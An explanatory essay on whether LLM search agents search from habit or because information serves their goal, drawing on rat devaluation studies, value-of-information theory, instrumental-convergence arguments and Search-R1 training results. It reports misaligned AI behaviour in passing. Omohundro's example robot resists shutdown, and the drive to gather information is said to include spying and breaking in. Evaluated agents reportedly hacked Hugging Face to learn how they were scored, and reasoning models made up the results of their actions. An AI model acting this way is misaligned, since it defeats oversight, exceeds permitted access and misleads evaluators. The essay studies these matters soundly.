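# Do Language Models Search Out of Habit or Because Information Serves Their Goal?

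## Excess search and the two explanations of it

A search agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that can send several queries to a search engine before it answers a question. Such agents often look up things they could have answered from memory, and often keep searching after the results have stopped improving the answer. One main explanation is that the model searches because it expects the information to help with its task. The other is that searching is a habit from training, which the look of a question alone can trigger. The difference matters in practice because a model that searches to improve its answer should stop once it learns that a search cannot help, whereas a model that searches out of habit would continue.

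### How a search agent works

A language model learns from a very large body of text and keeps what it learned in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It can answer a user's question from those parameters alone. A search agent can also write a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the surrounding software passes to an outside program, in this case a search engine. The software then adds the results to the model's input. The model can then answer or search again, perhaps with a better query, up to a limit set by the developer.

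Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied this process on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using conversations that more than 600 users donated. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok, and some prompts led to well over ten. Claude sent its queries one at a time, while the other platforms sent several at once.

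The decision to search at all matters most for excess search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) includes two questions that illustrate this. The first is which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The Arms Trade Treaty appears many times in any capable model's training data, so a model that searches before giving that answer has searched needlessly. The second is which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. The model has to search for this because the answer comes from a single day's market report, published after the models were trained.

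Models differ greatly in how often they search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on only 2 of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's 200 textbook questions, so needless searches are not inevitable. But when Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 user prompts to four models from the first half of 2026, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Claude gained little from the extra searching. On the prompts where it searched, its answers scored 3.29 out of 5 for factuality with search and 3.41 with search switched off, though search made them somewhat more complete.

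Part of the variation comes from the standing instructions that developers place before the user's question. When Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat searched on, so much of the tendency to search must come from the model itself.

### Measuring the excess

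Excess search means search calls that, judged after the fact, did not improve the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who will be president of the United States in 2075. A model without a search tool replies that nobody knows, while a model with one starts a long chain of reasoning and begins to search.

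To measure the excess, they took the questions that a model had got right, including unanswerable ones where the right response is to decline. They counted the model's searches, then had it respond again without the last search, without the last two, and so on until none were left. The smallest number of searches that still gave a correct response was the number needed. Across six models from 2024 and 2025, the average was 0.620 searches made and 0.364 needed, an excess of about 70%. Llama-3.3-70B made 0.958 and needed 0.518, while Mistral-Small-24B made 0.236 and needed 0.165. Both overall averages are below one because the models did not search at all on many questions. In absolute terms, the excess was about one search for every four questions, which is less than the percentage might suggest.

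Xie and colleagues do not use this as their main metric. It takes a lot of compute because the model has to answer each question several times, and it leaves out every question the model got wrong, where much fruitless searching may happen. A model that guesses correctly without any search results also counts as having needed none. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that models can be right for the wrong reasons, or waver between right and wrong as results come in.

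Their preferred measure is the total number of tokens a model uses across all questions, divided by the number of correct responses. Tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write. Each token written counts as one, each token read as a quarter, and each search as 500. When they let o4-mini make up to three searches instead of none, its overall accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.9%, and its token total per correct response rose from about 720 to 4,660. When they raised the limit to 19, accuracy slipped to 60.1% and the token total per correct response reached 9,120. However, half of their test questions have no answer, and ordinary users may ask fewer such questions.

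All of these figures rely on hindsight. Someone who looks up a train time and finds they had remembered it correctly may still have been right to check, especially if missing the train would have been a disaster. The expected gain from looking before deciding, which economists call the value of information, can be positive even when the search turns out to change nothing. Xie and colleagues accept something like this when they say that long searches may be justified in medical diagnosis and wasteful in casual chat. So even a careful count of excess searches cannot show why the model made them.

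### What the rats did

Animal psychologists had the same difficulty with rats. When a rat has learned to press a lever for food, watching it press does not reveal whether it wants the food or is merely responding to the sight of the lever.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell whether an action is done out of habit or for its goal. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the earned food, and the control group an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the earned food was sucrose pellets, and the rats acquired the aversion to it through pairings with injections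 of lithium chloride, which made them ill. When the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

It matters that the lever delivered no pellets during the test. If pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned then that pressing now produced something nasty. Since none did, the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are disgusting. This procedure, called outcome devaluation, makes an action's outcome worthless after training to see whether the action stops.

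Adams later found that rats given long training kept pressing despite the devaluation, working for a pellet they would refuse to eat. Other laboratories have repeated this result many times, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, defines a habit as a well-practised behaviour that cues set off automatically, without the goal in mind. An animal performs a goal-directed action because it remembers and values the goal.

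The amount of practice alone does not determine whether an animal's action becomes a habit or stays goal-directed. In experiments from Bouton's laboratory, a 30-second tone signaled when rats could earn food by pressing a lever. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, their pressing was still goal-directed, although about 360 can be enough to create a habit when there is no tone. Pressing had earned food in only half of the tones. When it earned food in every tone, a habit formed. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to an action once a cue reliably predicts its reward. The rule has exceptions. For example, when the cue was the lever sliding into the box, habits formed whether or not the cue reliably predicted food. Although the numbers should not be carried over to language models, the results do mean that a long history of reward is not enough to infer a habit.

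Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for goal-directed action: the animal acts on knowledge of what the action leads to, and it wants that outcome when it chooses. Devaluation tests whether the action depends on wanting the outcome, and contingency degradation tests whether it depends on the knowledge. In contingency degradation, the experimenter makes food equally available whether or not the rat presses the lever, and a goal-directed rat presses less.

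### Stored values and planning

Reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of learning from reward, has a model of each kind of control. In the version usually matched with habit, the learner stores one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates how much reward will follow in the long run, and the learner corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

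Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and η sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the surprise, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the learner had expected.

The stored number reflects only how much reward has followed pressing and contains no information about pellets. A planner keeps a record of what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and uses it to work out the best action when it has to choose. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 during training and −1 after the poisoning. The planner calculates that pressing now leads to an outcome worth −1, so it stops at once. The other learner still has a value near 1 stored for pressing, because it was not pressing when the pellets made it ill, and it keeps pressing until new experience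 lowers that value. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predictive representations* that stored values are quick to consult, but that after the rewards change, the learner needs a lot of new experience to correct them.

Habits do not correspond exactly to stored values. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) cites newer accounts in which repetition builds habits, and adds that habit and goal-directed control can jointly produce the same action. Repetition matters for language models because many are trained by imitation, learning to reproduce recorded examples of research by people or other models. This training provides plenty of repetition without any reward.

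Some learners fall between habit and step-by-step planning. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) describes one that stores which situations tend to follow which, separately from what they are worth. It adapts quickly when an outcome loses its value, but slowly when actions start to have different consequences. So an agent can pass a devaluation test without planning step by step.

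### What each explanation predicts about search

In search, the query corresponds to the lever press and the information to the pellet. Search is goal-directed if the model chooses it because it expects the information to help it reach its goal, so that the searching changes when the expectation or the goal changes. The information is then an instrumental subgoal, which the model pursues only because it helps with a further goal. Search is habitual if the model searches in response to a cue that was present when training rewarded searching or had the model imitate it, regardless of what the information is now worth. The cue might be a proper name, a date or the form of a factual question.

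| What changes | If search is goal-directed | If search is habitual |
|---|---|---|
| Each search costs more | Fewer searches, and the least promising go first | Little change while the question looks the same |
| A right answer matters more | More searches where the model is unsure | Little change |
| The information can no longer help | Searching stops | Searching continues |
| The usual cue is missing but the need remains | Searching continues | Searching drops |

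There is already some evidence for the last row. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored models from −1 to 1 on questions about recent news. Models gained credit for searching and then answering correctly, and lost it for most failures to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 when the question contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", and 0.57 to 0.58 when it did not. This difference fits both explanations. The cue may trigger a habit of searching, but a word like "recent" is also good evidence that the answer is newer than the model's training data, so a goal-directed model would respond to it too. A better test would keep the cue but make the information useless to the model.

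Checking whether a model searches less when searches take more time or money is a weaker test of goal-directedness than it seems. Many search agents learn from an outcome-only reward, which scores the final answer and ignores how many calls the model made. A model trained this way might pursue correct answers without trying to limit its searches. It would then search for even the smallest improvement and still be goal-directed. Checking whether the model skips searches that cannot improve the answer avoids this problem, because those searches are pointless even if they take no time or money. A habit can also look like good judgement, for instance if the training examples that included an instruction to be brief contained no searches.

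A large amount of searching is not in itself a sign of goal-directedness. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure the blocks' heights as often as they liked, but only roughly, and they often took too few measurements. In a related task, the researchers treated the number of measurements as a sign of persistence. They conceded that this number could not separate deliberate from habitual behaviour, because a language model can get stuck repeating the same output.

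### Where the behaviour came from and what controls it now

What in training caused excess search and what controls it now are separate questions, though people often confuse them. For example, reward taught all the rats to press the lever, but afterwards some pressed it to get the pellet and others pressed it out of habit.

Xie and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning for search agents often rewards only the final outcome, which encourages longer reasoning. Even if this also causes the extra searches, it doesn't show which explanation is right. The training could have left a reflex or taught the model to expect that searching improves answers, and the model would search more in either case. Sensible searching also doesn't show how the model learned it, since a model that responds to the usefulness of information may have picked that up by imitating sensible researchers. Finding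 out what controls the behaviour now requires changing the value of the information after training and observing what the model does. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a machine version of the devaluation experiment for this purpose.

### Good aim, poor self-knowledge

A model might also search to get the answer right and still search too much, because it underestimates what it knows. All five models in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study answered at least 98.5% of the textbook questions correctly without searching. If a model with that record put its chance of being right at 60%, looking up the arms treaty would be reasonable given that mistaken estimate. Xie and colleagues suspect a similar cause, since they closely link over-searching to a model's ability to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

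*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that consistent failure may come from limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Everitt and colleagues allow for this in their measure, which scores a model's result from 0, for random choice, to 1, for the best that a model with the same abilities could do. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can therefore build a poor tower and still count as fully goal-directed.

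A model that underestimates what it knows and a model that searches out of habit can produce identical search logs. Correcting the model's estimate should distinguish the two explanations, for example by showing it convincing evidence that its unaided answers to questions of this kind are nearly always right. A model that had underestimated its knowledge should then search less, while a model searching out of habit would continue as before, so teaching it what it knows would do little to reduce its excess searches.

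## The case that models search because information serves their goal

According to the goal-directed explanation, a model searches when it expects the improvement in its result to outweigh the resources the search uses. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, makes this comparison exact. It also shows that a perfectly rational agent can make many searches that turn out unnecessary, so a long search log is weaker evidence of habit than it looks.

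### When a search is worth making

Take a question with one right answer. Let p be the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to being right if it answers from memory, and let q be the probability that it will be right if it searches first. The stakes, S, are how much better a right answer is than a wrong one, and c is the cost of searching in the same units. If a wrong answer is worth zero, answering from memory is worth Sp on average, and searching first is worth Sq − c. Searching is therefore better when

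S(q − p) > c

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a search costs 0.02, and searching always produces the right answer, so that q is 1. The model should then search whenever its confidence is below 0.98. If a right answer is worth only 0.1, the cut-off falls to 0.8, because a search now costs a fifth of what a right answer is worth. If a right answer is worth 10, the cut-off rises to 0.998. So we can't judge whether a model was right to search at 90% confidence without knowing the value of a right answer and the cost of a search.

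The same rule determines when to stop. If a good source raises the model's confidence from 0.6 to 0.97, another search can add at most 0.03, which is barely enough to justify it. But some searches are useful only in combination. To find out where a film's director was born, a model may first have to look up who the director was, and that search doesn't improve its accuracy until it has made the next one. In such cases, q and c have to cover the whole sequence of searches.

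*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to agents that question a user instead of a search engine. The software has the language model estimate how likely each possible answer to the task is, then simulates the user's replies to several candidate questions. The agent asks the best question if its expected benefit exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise commits to an answer. In one experiment, the agent received 1 point for correctly guessing an animal or 10 for correctly diagnosing a disease. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 using the rule and 11.49 using the best fixed confidence threshold. The fixed threshold probably does worse because, under the formula above, the right threshold depends on the stakes. The experiment shows how an agent behaves when it weighs the value of information, but because outside software imposed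 the rule, it doesn't show whether language models do this unaided.

### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks each one is. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

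The proof is short. Someone who acts without looking has to choose a single action to cover every possible result. Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each result, and remains free to choose the same action every time. Looking first therefore can't have a lower expected value. In symbols, where e is a possible result of looking, a is an available action and EU is expected utility:

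Σ P(e) max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

The left side is the value of looking and then choosing, summed over all possible results, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate this with a bet on a racehorse that wins or loses one dollar. Suppose the bettor gives the horse an even chance, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster predicts a win half the time. The bettor puts the horse's chance at 70% after a favourable tip and 30% after an unfavourable one. The bettor then bets only after a favourable tip, when the bet is worth 40 cents on average, so listening to the tipster is worth 20 cents. Now suppose the two chances are 70% and 60%. The bettor would bet after either tip, so the tip is worth nothing. As Torsell explains, looking is strictly better only if some possible result would change the choice.

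The theorem has demanding conditions. Looking must use no money, time or other resources, must not lead to missed opportunities, and must not affect the events on which success depends. The reasoner must choose whatever has the highest expected utility and must revise its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. It must also know beforehand that it will do both. Even then, the theorem guarantees an improvement only in expectation, and a particular tip can still mislead.

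Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even in simple-looking cases. In their example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that points to one of 60 positions. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. The person can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the person bets on even and loses. A person who glances loses this way at every position, so it is better not to look. The example is controversial because it assumes that people can't always tell exactly what evidence a glance has given them.

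Search agents are more likely to break the theorem's conditions in an ordinary way, by taking what they read at face value. A model that believes the top result regardless of its source can expect searching to help and still end up less accurate. Amani and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had slightly lower factuality scores with search, which would be consistent with this. Such a model could still be searching to get the answer right, and its mistake would be trusting the results too much.

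If a model uses results well and isn't penalised for its calls, heavy searching isn't a sign of irrationality. When c is zero, as it is under an outcome-only reward, the rule is to search whenever q is greater than p. The calls still take the user's time and money, so a search can be wasteful for the user but worthwhile by the standard the model learned in training.

When a search can't help and carries no penalty, q equals p and c is zero, so an ideal agent has no reason to search or to avoid searching. Experimenters who want to detect pointless searching should therefore attach at least a small penalty to each call, which gives a goal-directed model a reason to stop.

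### Why sensible searches look wasted afterwards

Suppose a model faces ten questions and correctly estimates that it has a 90% chance of answering each one right. A right answer earns 1 point. A search always produces the right answer but deducts 0.02 points. Each search raises the chance of being right by 0.1, for an expected net gain of 0.08 points. The model therefore scores 9.8 if it searches every time, compared with an expected 9 if it never searches.

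Yet about nine of the ten searches will only confirm what the model would have answered anyway, and in about a third of sets of ten questions, all ten will. Someone reviewing the log afterwards would count those nine searches as excess, but a model that skipped them would also have skipped the tenth, because it could not have known which of its answers was wrong.

By the measure that Xie and colleagues used to get their 70% figure, this model would look very wasteful, because it made ten searches and needed one, an excess of 900%. In their study, about 41% of the searches were unnecessary. An ideal agent would produce the same share if it searched only when its chance of being right from memory was 41%, assuming again that searching always gave the right answer. The size of the excess therefore can't establish that the models searched badly. This doesn't show that they searched well, since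 real searches are less reliable and half of the questions in that study had no answer.

Underconfidence makes the excess larger. With the values used above, a model that can answer 98.5% of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's 200 textbook questions correctly from memory should not search, because each search would gain it an average of 0.015 points and lose it 0.02. If the model believes it is right only 90% of the time, it will expect a net gain of 0.08 points from each search and will look up all 200 answers. Three of those searches would correct a mistake and 197 would change nothing, so the model would gain 3 points from corrections and lose 4 from searching.

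### Information as a means to almost any goal

A more general argument holds that information is useful for almost any goal, not just for getting a right answer, so a capable AI system would seek it whatever it was trying to do. Omohundro (2007) made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it could not play chess while off. It would also try to understand itself, improve itself and acquire resources such as energy and matter.

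*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, lists information as a separate drive, which the talk does not. It includes trading, spying, breaking in and better sensors as ways to get information.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. Information is one such aim because it leads to better decisions. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He notes that nobody has a drive to fill in tax returns, yet many people do it because it saves them trouble. The comparison suits goal-directed search, which should stop when information no longer serves the goal, just as people would immediately stop filling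 in tax returns if the government abolished them.

His closest parallel to excess search is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. It can then repeat the tests in case the first ones went wrong, and repeat them again after that. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. A search agent that keeps confirming an answer it has already found could be doing the same thing on a small scale, and a modest penalty for each check would stop it.

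Bostrom adds that agents will not always want to know more. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and if learning takes time, effort or storage, it may prefer to stay ignorant. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Some philosophers think the general argument proves much less than it seems to. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he doesn't intend to try, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its mind first, since that would delay the milk.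 If a user is in a hurry and a model could answer at once, more information might likewise not be worth searching for, even if it would be useful to have.

Gallow then asks which choices an agent would tend to favour if its desires were picked at random from all possible desires. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or offer more choices later, but none towards cognitive enhancement, the heading under which Bostrom discusses information. One possible reply is that this is the wrong test, because an agent with random desires might be equally likely to favour either of any two particular plans even if nearly all of the best plans start by acquiring the same useful thing.

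This dispute matters less for search agents than for Bostrom's conclusions about superintelligence. Gallow accepts as fair, but sets aside, the concern that an AI system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have some random desire. If a search agent wants to answer the question correctly, it has reason to search whenever doing so raises the chance of a correct answer enough to justify the resources it uses. This holds whether or not information would also help with almost every other goal.

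Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions a different step. Bostrom's argument relies on the idea that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goals, so it needs an account of what promoting a goal means. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit, and finds that neither kind supports the conclusion that almost any superintelligence would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources. His starting point, that reasons depend on what promotes an agent's goals, also applies to the more modest case of a model looking something up. A person who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not one full of holes. Similarly, the fact that information is generally useful gives a model no reason to make a search that cannot improve the answer it is working on.

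These arguments are also hard to apply to actual models because they concern ideal or highly capable agents. Omohundro expected AI systems to become rational by examining their own design and removing flaws that a competitor could exploit, but a search agent does not redesign itself between queries. Training may well have made it search where searching tends to help, but a habit could produce the same pattern, just as a driver's habit of checking the mirror is useful without any calculation. The arguments explain why a rational agent in the model's position might search a lot, but they do not show that the model searches for that reason.

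Some current agents seem to seek information in order to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluator METR (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Agents that can seek information for a purpose may still run routine searches out of habit.

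### Separating effort from ability

A more systematic way to find out whether models gather information for a goal is to see how much of their ability they use when the goal requires it. The block-stacking experiments by Everitt and colleagues did this. Their score is a fraction:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result)

Suppose towers made from randomly chosen blocks averaged 15 centimetres. A model that could manage 18 but built towers averaging 17 would score two thirds.

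Finding out what a model could manage is difficult. In the tower task, the model had to pick the two tallest of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and its measurements were typically off by about 10% of a block's height. The researchers told the model that repeated measurements would give a better estimate. Averaging four of them halves the typical error. In a separate task, the researchers had the same model measure a single block and state its height, and recorded its error. They then simulated the tower task by adding errors of that size to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The resulting towers showed what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task.

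The eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly fell short of this. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a suboptimal tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The larger task also gave the models more text to handle, but the researchers found that this did not explain the drop.

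Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when instructed to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. A goal-directed agent should respond in this direction, but even with encouragement the model fell well short of what it could do.

These results give mixed support to the view that models search because they value information. Models that scored higher on goal-directedness tended to take more measurements when measuring was their only task, as one would expect if they measured to get a good estimate. But a model that valued information for its usefulness should have measured more before building, since measuring was easy and could change which blocks it chose. Oddly, language models gather too little information when it would clearly help and too much when they already know the answer.

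Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short or finish promptly, which could explain why the models took too few measurements. Such background goals should also discourage needless searches, though, so they can't easily explain why models measure too little but search when they don't need to. The comparison between measuring and searching is loose because the blocks experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions. Developers also train many models specifically to search, and are unlikely to have trained them to measure imaginary blocks. Models may therefore decide whether to search differently from how they decide whether to measure, which is easier to explain if searching is partly a habit.

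### What would count against the goal-directed explanation

Anyone can make the goal-directed explanation fit any search log by adjusting its assumptions after seeing the log. If a model searches for something it obviously knows, perhaps it underestimated its knowledge, thought the stakes were high, or saw no downside to searching. A fair test has to set values for the model's confidence, the stakes, and the downside of searching before anyone looks at how often the model searched.

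For example, researchers could ask a model how confident it is in an answer and tell it how many points a right answer earns and how many a search deducts. Suppose it reports 90% confidence and has been told that searching always gives the right answer. If a search deducts 0.02 points, the model should search when a right answer earns 1 point and answer from memory when a right answer earns 0.1. A model that searches equally often in both cases is not following the rule. This result would count against the explanation without refuting it, since the model's goal may not include earning these points.

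Good's theorem suggests a test that does not depend on prices. A search can improve an answer only if some result could change it. Researchers could replace the real search results with convincing evidence for a different answer and see whether the model changes its answer. A model that keeps its answer on a single question may have good reason to distrust the evidence. But if a model keeps searching and the results almost never affect its answers, the searches are not helping it answer correctly. They could still serve another purpose, such as finding sources to cite, so the test should use questions for which the user wants no sources.

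The order in which a model gives up searches would reveal more than the total. Higher stakes or cheaper calls make more searches worthwhile, but if searching is equally reliable for two questions, they can't make it more valuable on the one the model knows than on the one it doesn't. So if a model regularly looks up things it knows and answers from memory when it doesn't know, neither cost nor stakes can justify that pattern. It could still be rational if the model wrongly believes that it knows the second group of answers and not the first. Researchers can check this by asking for its confidence before it has a chance to search.

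## The case that search is a habit left by reward and imitation

Training could make searching a habit in two ways. Reward can strengthen everything the model did before it gave a right answer, and imitation can teach the model to copy searches by people or other models without their reasons for searching.

### How a useless search survives reward training

Search-R1, a widely used method from 2025, trains a search agent on questions with known answers. The model can search a copy of Wikipedia before it replies. Its reward is outcome-only, meaning that it depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one.

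The program has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts. In a common version of the algorithm, called GRPO, the credit for attempt i is

A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the reward for that attempt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the attempts at the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and three of five attempts are right. Each right attempt then gets a credit of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of the right attempts becomes more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

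*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) explains that Search-R1 gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If the model found the answer with its first search and then made two more, the extra searches also get +0.82. *ABSeeker* (2026) points out that a correct attempt can contain steps that discarded useful evidence, and that the final reward does not distinguish these from the steps that helped.

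Useless searches also occur in wrong attempts, however, where they lose credit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, worked out what is left after the gains and losses cancel. If a share p of n attempts has some feature, the total credit of those attempts is

n p (1 − p) Δ / σ

where Δ is how much more often the attempts with the feature are right. Liu and colleagues used the formula for attempts that found a passage containing the answer, but the algebra also works for attempts that contain an unneeded search. If that search has no effect on accuracy and the attempts are otherwise alike, Δ is zero on average, and so is the credit. Training then has no steady tendency to strengthen the search or to remove it. A small charge for each search would change this, because attempts with the extra search would earn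 slightly less every time.

Two things can still make useless searches more common. One is chance. With only a handful of attempts per question, the correct ones will sometimes happen to be the ones with extra searches. The other is that a model uses the same parameters for every question. When searching helps with questions the model can't answer from memory, training makes it search more, and some of that tendency will carry over to similar questions it can answer from memory.

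Liu and colleagues examined which tokens gained credit in a Search-R1 training run on a 3-billion-parameter model. Of those tokens, 33–40% came either from searches made after the answer had already appeared or from attempts that answered correctly although no search result contained the answer. Among correct attempts that did find the answer, the share of text spent on further searches grew overall during training. Their definition of a redundant search is rough, though, because it includes sensible checks of a second source.

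The same training also made the model rely more on memory in some tests. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts, the share of right answers backed by a search result fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. An outcome-only reward therefore doesn't always produce more searching, because training strengthens guessing from memory when guessing works often enough.

Something similar happens to the reasoning that models write before they answer. In one experiment, a model learned to approve or deny loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians. When researchers prevented it from writing any reasoning after training, it still made mostly the same decisions. Its reasoning had become vestigial, meaning that the model still wrote it but no longer needed it. The model had written such reasoning before many rewarded decisions, and training gave it no incentive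 to stop.

Search-R1 training can preserve even stranger text. When asked who Jared Kushner's father-in-law was, a 3-billion-parameter model began reasoning in English, drifted into a jumble of foreign scripts and computer code, and finally answered "Donald Trump", which earned the reward because it was right. The logs of that training run contained 88 right answers with similar gibberish. Unneeded searches can easily survive this kind of training too.

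### Whether a rewarded model wants the reward

Rewarding a model for right answers does not necessarily give it the goal of answering correctly, according to an argument that has been influential in AI alignment since 2022. Reward is a number that the training program uses to change the model, and the model need not contain any representation of it. The change strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded behaviour, whether the model worked out what it needed to know or searched in reaction to a proper name.

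Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible. They want food, friends and other things that used to go along with having descendants. In the same way, rewarding right answers favours anything that regularly accompanied them in training, including searching.

The argument shows that search could be a habit, but not that it is one. Its original version also mostly left out what a language model learns before reward training. The model is first trained on a lot of text about people pursuing goals, so it may already reason in a goal-directed way, and reward could strengthen that reasoning. Researchers have to vary the training and see how the searching changes to find out what reward produces.

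### What happened when Search-R1 was trained in different ways

A researcher did this in May 2026 by retraining Search-R1 in many versions. The main comparison had 16 models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Half had 3 billion parameters and half 7 billion. Half were base models, which had only learned to continue text, and half had also learned to follow instructions. The researcher trained half with GRPO and half with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with a second network's estimate of the expected reward.

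The training questions also differed. Half of the models trained on Natural Questions, where one lookup is usually enough, and half on HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts. The models then answered questions from six test sets, with at most three rounds of searching per question. The table gives the average number of searches per question at the point in each run where the model scored best.

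| Test set | Type of question | Trained on Natural Questions | Trained on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Single lookup | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| TriviaQA | Single lookup | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| PopQA | Single lookup | 1.34 | 1.55 |
| HotpotQA | Several facts | 1.56 | 1.79 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Several facts | 1.88 | 2.11 |
| MuSiQue | Several facts | 1.86 | 2.15 |

Training on harder questions raised the average number of searches by about 0.2 on every test set, including those where one lookup is enough. The researcher concluded that the models had learned to search a bit more in general, without learning which questions needed it. We would expect this from a habit, but a goal-directed model could show the same shift if the harder questions had taught it to treat its memory as less reliable.

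Eleven of the 16 models, including all eight of the larger ones, searched more when a question needed several facts. They made between 0.54 and 0.87 more searches per question, with one of the larger models going from 2.03 to 2.87. The other five, all with 3 billion parameters, made about one search per question regardless of difficulty. Habit could explain part of the increase, because questions that need several facts often have a recognisable form, and the first result may contain a new name that triggers another search. Still, the larger models adjusted their searching to the question better than most of the smaller ones, and the search agents that people use are usually larger still.

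The researcher also trained four of the 3-billion-parameter models with a prompt that stated how many searches they could make. The two GRPO models made 1.14 and 1.40 searches without this information and 1.58 and 1.55 with it. The two PPO models dropped from 3.67 and 3.98 to 2.24 and 1.80. Their counts could exceed three because the model sometimes put several searches into one round. All four models ended up around two searches, as though the stated limit had moved a single setting for how often to search.

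When one of the PPO models searched less, its average score fell from 0.403 to 0.329, although the searches it gave up had carried no penalty. A model that aimed at correct answers and had learned that searching helped should have used its whole allowance. But the other PPO model's score hardly changed, and because each condition had only one training run, some of these differences may be due to chance.

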